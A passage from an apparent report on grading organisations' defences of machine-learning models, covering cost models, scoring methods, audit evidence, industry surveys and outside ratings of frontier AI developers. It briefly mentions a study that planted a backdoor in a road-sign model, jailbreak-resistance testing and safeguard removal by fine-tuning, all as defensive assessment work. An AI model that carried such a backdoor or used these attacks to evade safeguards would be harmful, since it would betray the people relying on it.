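| Proportional to the square of the score | As low as allowed | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10% |

For robust training, the third curve may be the most realistic of the four. A firm has to set up its attack software and find skilled testers before it hardens its first model, and can then use them for the others. If so, the ratio favours full implementation. But the last few models or attacks might be unusually difficult, in which case the ratio would favour partial implementation. The firm has to estimate its own costs to find out which is true.

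It also has to decide what protection is worth, which the ratio leaves out. The best-known model of security spending includes this value. As *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains, Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 that a firm should maximise the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. They assumed that each further dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before.

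Under this aim, the best score on Breier and colleagues' own curve depends on how much a firm values coverage. A firm whose models steer cars would presumably value it more than one whose models write slogans. Suppose a firm scores 0.5 for robust training. It should stop at 0.75 if a percentage point of coverage is worth 454 units to it, continue to 0.87 if a point is worth 1,000 units, and go all the way to full implementation if a point is worth more than about 1,800 units.

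Gordon and Loeb's results also depend on an assumed curve. For two families of curves, they found that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, and many people quote this as a rule. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs another curve that meets their conditions but makes it worth spending almost 50%. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%. Willemson saw no reason to assume either original family describes a real case, and the same objection applies to the curve of Breier and colleagues.

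### Whether protection adds up

The formulas also assume that protection is linear, so going from 0 to 0.1 on a control adds as much coverage as going from 0.9 to 1. But when attackers weigh costs against gains, the last part of the improvement can be worth far more than the first.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, extended the Gordon–Loeb model with an attacker who pays for each attempt and chooses how many to make. Take their example in which an attempt costs a tenth of what a breach is worth to the attacker. Their formulas then give:

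| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a breach when the attacker makes the most profitable number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 24% | 63% |
| 9.5% or less | 0%, because attacking no longer pays |

Reducing the attacker's success rate from 50% to 24% makes the firm only moderately safer, while the smaller reduction from 24% to 9.5% ends the attacks. Ebel and Mitra found that a defender facing an attacker who responds this way should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon–Loeb model suggests. The best amount to spend can also jump when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly.

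The attacker in this model is rational and knows the odds, which many real attackers don't. Deterrence also gets harder as attacks become cheaper. If an automated attempt costs a thousandth of the gain, the attacker gives up only when the success rate falls to about 0.1%. But the model still shows that stopping at 0.75 can be a false economy, because the firm may have paid for most of the defence and remain worth attacking.

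### Averages and attackers who choose

Total coverage is an average, so good protection in one place makes up for poor protection in another. Suppose a firm fully implements load balancing and data storage but ignores adversarial attacks, and so scores 0 for robust training. Its coverage is 80% of the attainable total, higher than the 73% that the paper's recommended scores produce. Yet the proactive integrity of A1, the asset that depends most on robust training, has a protection score of only 0.23.

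An average makes sense for risks that strike at random. Disks fail whether or not they are backed up, so backing up three-quarters of a firm's disks prevents roughly three-quarters of the losses. Attackers, however, look for the disk without a backup. In the game-theory model of *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), the attacker sees how well each target is protected and attacks the one with the least protection. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calls the defender's problem in such a contest a "weakest-link" objective, in which the defender has to secure every vulnerability because the attacker needs only one.

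The same thing can happen within the robust-training score. Suppose a firm has four critical models that control the same payments, and attacks succeed 10% of the time against three of them and 90% of the time against the fourth. The average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who finds the fourth model succeeds 90% of the time. Making the first three models perfectly robust would lower the average to 22.5% but leave that attacker's success rate unchanged.

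Huang and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated improvements to five open-source AI projects. They gave up to eight security controls in each project the highest score and recalculated how feasible 54 attack techniques would be. The sum of the feasibility scores fell by between 7% and 18%, but the worst case didn't change in any project, because at least one technique remained at the highest level of feasibility. An organisation that tracked only the sum would have seen progress in all five projects. The simulation changed only scores, and it covered general security controls such as vulnerability scanning.

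Other ways of combining scores are less forgiving. Suppose a firm has scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 for the three controls in the Breier example:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted average, as in total coverage | 82% |
| Weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight | 63% |
| Lowest score | 10% |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads financial documents, recommends reporting the first two only as secondary summaries, alongside the individual scores and fixed minimum requirements. Even a method labelled "worst-case" may contain an average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a method that takes a model's least safe response to each test item and then averages the results across a group of items.

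The lowest score isn't always the right one to use. *KYA* (2026), a scheme for scoring the risk of AI agents, uses different rules for different factors. It takes the maximum for data sensitivity, because an agent that handles health records is high-risk whatever else it handles. It takes the sum for capabilities, because an agent that can both run code and control a computer's command line is more dangerous than one that can do only one.

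A similar distinction applies to robustness. If several models guard the same payments, the weakest one determines the risk. If each model can cause a separate loss, the firm should add up the expected losses. Huang and colleagues score a defence by taking the lowest score among the controls it can't do without and the highest among those that can replace one another, then using the lower of the two.

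Some later schemes avoid a single total. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) gives each type of attack its own risk score, based on how feasible it is for a particular attacker, how often it has succeeded in published research and how much harm it would do. It then ranks the attacks, so a serious weakness stays visible. Breier also kept some measurements separate in later work with Schröder, *RMF* (2024). They planted a backdoor in a model that reads road signs and measured the damage and the attacker's effort. The effort came to 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, and 9% of a processor with about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no consistent way to convert steps, seconds and memory into one number, so they advise reading the values separately.

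### Setting minimum thresholds

Breier and colleagues let an organisation set thresholds for individual controls, assets or groups of controls, though their example uses only the minimum of 0.1. The US defence scheme, CMMC, combines a threshold with a total score. To get conditional status at Level 2, a contractor must score at least 80% of the maximum, according to the scheme's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*. The contractor must also meet every requirement worth 3 or 5 points, with one exception for encryption that lacks official validation, according to TrustedSec, a security consultancy.

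The firm with no robust training would narrowly pass the first test, since its coverage is 80.2%. It would fail the second if robust training were mandatory. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department suspended its third-party assessments in July 2026. However, contractors' self-assessments use the same scoring.

A threshold also makes the recommended scores depend less on the cost curve. If costs are proportional to the score, raising the minimum from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the best scores from 1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and raises coverage from 36% to 65%. If costs are proportional to the square of the score, the same increase raises coverage from 10% to 50%. In both cases, the minimum determines how much robust training the firm does, so the firm should base it on the harm an attack could cause.

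A firm could meet a minimum overall score for robust training while leaving one critical model unprotected. The threshold should therefore apply to each critical model, preferably as a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate under the attacks in that model's threat model. The firm should set the threshold before testing, and one failing model should keep the firm below it, however well the others do.

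Giving each model its own line in the Breier calculation would also help, but it changes the weights. Robust training currently accounts for 20 of the 24 points for the proactive confidentiality of A1, or 83%. Two lines with the same base weights and mappings would account for 40 of 44, or 91%, even though the firm had done nothing new. The assessor can prevent this by halving the mappings.

With separate lines, the firm can price the next grade from its own estimates. Suppose the firm with 20 models could train its 4 critical models against a wider range of attacks for 8,000 units a year, or extend the existing training to the other 16 for 24,000. It expects the first option to prevent losses of 30,000 units a year and the second to prevent losses of 2,000. If each option raised the implementation score from 0.5 to 0.75, the Breier formulas would assign both a cost of 750 units and 5 points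 of coverage. By the firm's estimates, the first option would save a net 22,000 units a year and the second would lose 22,000.

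## Checking the evidence behind a grade

An assessor can check most robustness grades with five documents: the inventory of models, the attack set, the training records, the test results for the version in use, and the list of accepted exceptions. A firm needs most of these to do robustness work properly, so an assessor has reason to doubt the grade if the firm has to write them specially for the assessment.

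### What to ask for at each grade

| Grade claimed | What to ask for | What would disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Not implemented | The inventory, and the training records of a few recent models | Records showing that someone trained a critical model against attacks |
| Partially implemented | An inventory with the critical models marked, a dated attack set, and training records and test results for each critical model | A critical model with no training record, or an attack set written after the training |
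| Fully implemented | The same for every model, plus each model's threat model and all accepted exceptions | A model missing from the inventory, or an attack in a threat model that the training left out without an accepted exception |

The lowest grade needs checking too. Firms rarely understate their own work, but a security team might do so to get a bigger budget. Head office may also not know that one of its engineers has been hardening models for a year.

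The older checklist that Breier and colleagues cite covers whether a control is present, whether it works without errors, whether it achieves its purpose and whether people follow the procedure. For adversarial training, the training record shows only that the control is present. To check for errors, the assessor needs the attack's settings and the model's accuracy under a stronger attack during training, because a run that collapsed can leave the same "completed" entry as a good one. Test results show whether the training achieved its purpose. To find out whether staff follow the procedure, the assessor can look for an urgent update that someone released without repeating the training.

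Adversarial training may not remove a backdoor that came with the training data, so the file should also cover the data. Breier and colleagues suggest asking whether the data came from trustworthy sources, whether anyone checked its integrity, and whether the firm protected the finished model from unauthorised changes.

Dates and version numbers catch many problems before anyone reads a test report. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example claims "partially implemented" for its three critical models:

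| | Damage-photo classifier | Email assistant | Complaint sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack set written | 1 March | 1 March | 20 May |
| Training began | 10 March | 12 March | 2 May |
| Version tested | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Version in use | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Finding | Evidence supports the claim | No test of the current version | Attack set not fixed in advance |

The assessor should record that the evidence supports the claim for one model out of three. The email assistant may be fine, but nobody knows yet. The complaint sorter's team may have listed only the attacks that the model happened to resist.

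Version numbers can be wrong, so comparing fingerprints is safer. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint in the test report differs from that of the model on the server, the firm tested a different file. The reason may be innocent, since engineers often compress a model after testing to make it run faster, but the compressed model still needs its own test.

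The assessor should also choose one critical model and repeat part of its test. Suppose the firm reports an attack success rate of 10% and the assessor repeats 100 of the attempts. If the firm's figure is right, 14 or more will succeed about 12% of the time, so 14 successes are no reason to doubt it. The chance of 25 or more is far below one in a thousand.

The record of each accepted exception should list the model, the reason, any other protection in place, who approved the exception and when it ends. The approver should not belong to the team that built the model. A firm with 50 models and no exceptions on record probably isn't recording them.

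### What surveys show about practice

Surveys give only indirect evidence of how many firms could produce such a file, because most ask about security or responsible AI in general. In an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Most were large, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none were start-ups. Such a group was probably better prepared than average, so organisations in general may have been even less prepared at the time.

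*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports 15 interviews with practitioners at start-ups in Europe. Most did not know enough about how to secure a deployed model, and many confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security. If an assessor asks such a firm whether it protects its models from attack, the firm may say yes because it has a firewall.

Firms also had reasons not to hurry. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a larger survey of practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones, though they thought these incidents might be worth monitoring.

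*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews that Mink and colleagues held with 21 people and published in 2023. Mink and colleagues found that a major obstacle was practitioners' lack of exposure to adversarial attacks and to the tools for dealing with them. In their own survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This contrast is weak because the sample was so small and the result for education in machine learning had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

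In the largest of these studies, Reuel and colleagues surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 countries in February and March 2024. Senior executives answered for their companies. About 9% of companies reached the top level for organisational maturity, which covers policies, processes and leadership. Only 0.8% reached the top level for operational maturity, which covers measures applied to actual AI systems, and none reached both. The average operational score was around 35 out of 100, and 7% of companies scored zero.

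Reuel and colleagues see a gap between planning and execution, and warn that firms may look better prepared than they are. The gap is probably real, but the scoring exaggerates it. The five answers to an organisational question earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, while an operational measure earns either 100 points or none. A company that gave the second-highest answer to every question would score 75 for organisation and 0 for operations. To reach the top operational level, which starts at 87.5, it would have to require at least seven in eight measures everywhere.

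No company reached both top levels, but this is also less striking than it sounds, because only eight reached the top operational level. If each of those eight had the same 9% chance as any other company of reaching the top organisational level, there would be a 47% chance that none of them did.

Several biases probably push the scores up. Executives may describe their companies as they would like them to be, and those with something to be proud of are more likely to take part. An outside firm recruited respondents through channels such as LinkedIn and offered incentives, so the sample was not random. The survey also left out smaller companies and those that neither saw a relevant AI risk nor expected regulation. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and used anonymity and reverse-worded questions to reduce them.

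Another bias works in the opposite direction. Companies that named more risks tended to have lower operational scores. Reuel and colleagues suggest this is because more risks make the work more complicated, but each named risk also added measures to the average, so a firm that had thought harder about its risks could get a lower score.

None of these percentages measures how many companies use adversarial training. The question about measures against adversarial attacks came under reliability, and only 45% of the 1,000 companies named reliability as a risk, so about 450 would have answered it.

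Newer figures are more encouraging but just as broad. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a survey of business leaders conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. The survey had no respondents from China. Average maturity in responsible AI rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025 on a four-point scale, where 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. The share with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. In 2025, 72% considered cybersecurity a relevant AI risk and 61% were actively reducing it, up from 53% a year earlier. That 61% could include companies that only tightened their passwords, so the share that trains or tests models against attacks may be much lower.

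### Guarding against flattering self-assessment

The simplest safeguard is the SANS Institute rule that caps the score for undocumented claims at 2 out of 5. But firms apply the rule to themselves, and any "document, policy, or metric" lifts the cap, even a policy that nobody follows.

A companion document to the Cloud Security Alliance's maturity model lists the evidence an assessor should look at for each objective, such as logs, configurations, registry entries and training records. It also explains why a firm that meets the objective has probably reached the corresponding maturity level, which helps when a firm wants to substitute its own objective. The model marks the objectives that software can check. Logs are better evidence than policies because logs record what happened and are harder to write after the fact.

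"Which model did you last release without a test, and who agreed to it?" is harder to answer with a general assurance than "Do you test every model before release?", and the assessor can check the reply against release dates. An engineer who trained the models and a security specialist should answer separately. If they disagree about which attacks the training covered, the assessor can investigate why.

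Changes in self-ratings are also hard to interpret. In the AI Index survey, the share of organisations that called their response to AI incidents "excellent" fell from 28% to 18% in a year. Their responses may have got worse, or the organisations may have become more realistic as they experienced more incidents. A record of how long each incident took to fix would be more informative.

### How outsiders grade frontier developers

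Outside graders have less reason to inflate a company's grade, but they also see less of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed public documents, benchmark results and survey responses from the five companies that replied. They gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

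In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored only the written safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments that others have already made.

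These are the results for the five companies that both studies graded:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

The rankings are similar, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it assessed frameworks. SaferAI had also helped another company, G42, write its framework, which came third in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the scores.

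Most of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, but no company described a process intended to find them. A developer can therefore have detailed rules for biological weapons and cyberattacks but no commitment to look for other risks. A firm with a predefined attack set has the same gap if nobody has the job of adding to it.

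Companies don't always keep the commitments in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's tests, although its framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute looks at more than commitments, but it can't verify what companies say, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

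Neither study can replace a robustness test. Only a few of the institute's indicators concern attackers. These include rewards for reporting weaknesses and protection against users who remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Published test results are also limited. The AI Index compared seven leading models, and only GPT-5.2 had a reported score on StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks. A firm that builds on one of these models has to ask the developer for results or run its own tests.

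Small changes in letter grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.31 (C+) in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 (C) in July. The panel and the indicators changed slightly between the two, which could easily account for the difference of 0.03.

### When a grade expires

A grade describes particular models on a particular date. The Cloud Security Alliance considers it reasonable to reassess a security programme every year, with quarterly checks on the most important gaps if the risk is high. A year is too long for a model that changes every month, so certain events should also end a grade early:

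| Event | What is out of date | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results for the old version | Test the new version before release |
| Fine-tuning | Test results, even if the base model was hardened | Repeat the tests on the fine-tuned copy |
| Access to new tools or data | The threat model, and perhaps the decision that the model isn't critical | Classify the model again, then add and test new attacks |
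| Newly published attack | Any claim that relies on a defence the attack might break | Try the attack within a fixed time, such as 30 days |

The last row applies even if the firm has changed nothing. Stelling and colleagues recommend checking protective measures repeatedly because attackers may find new methods while a model stays the same. Someone at the firm has to follow new research and decide which attacks are relevant. If a new attack pushes a critical model past the firm's limit, the grade should lapse until the firm fixes the problem.

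Providers can also change a model without the customer doing anything. A firm that uses a model through a provider's interface should stay on a fixed version if the provider allows it. Otherwise, the firm should run the same small set of attacks every week and compare the results.

A grade based on a policy applies only to the version that was graded. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally as dangers approach. Anyone who relies on a developer's commitments should check that the current policy still contains them.

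### Signs of a misleading grade

| How the grade misleads | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| The firm left models out of the count | Cloud bills or purchase records list models that the inventory doesn't |
| The firm relabelled awkward models as not critical | The number of critical models fell shortly before the assessment |
| The attack was too weak | The report gives one attack at one strength, or robust accuracy is almost as high as clean accuracy |
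| The team tested its own defence | The same names appear on the training record and the test report |
| The test covered a protected route that some users bypass | The report doesn't say whether filters were on, or which users they cover |
| Exceptions have become the rule | The firm renews the same exceptions every year |
| An average hides a weak model | The firm gives one figure for several models |
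| The firm wrote the evidence for the assessor | Most of the files date from the week before the visit |
| The grade is out of date | The test report is older than the model's latest update |

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A firm may have fewer critical models because it shut one down, and a small firm may have only one person who can both train and test. The assessor should ask for the explanation and a record that supports it. If the firm has no such record, the assessor should leave the model out of the grade and state why.
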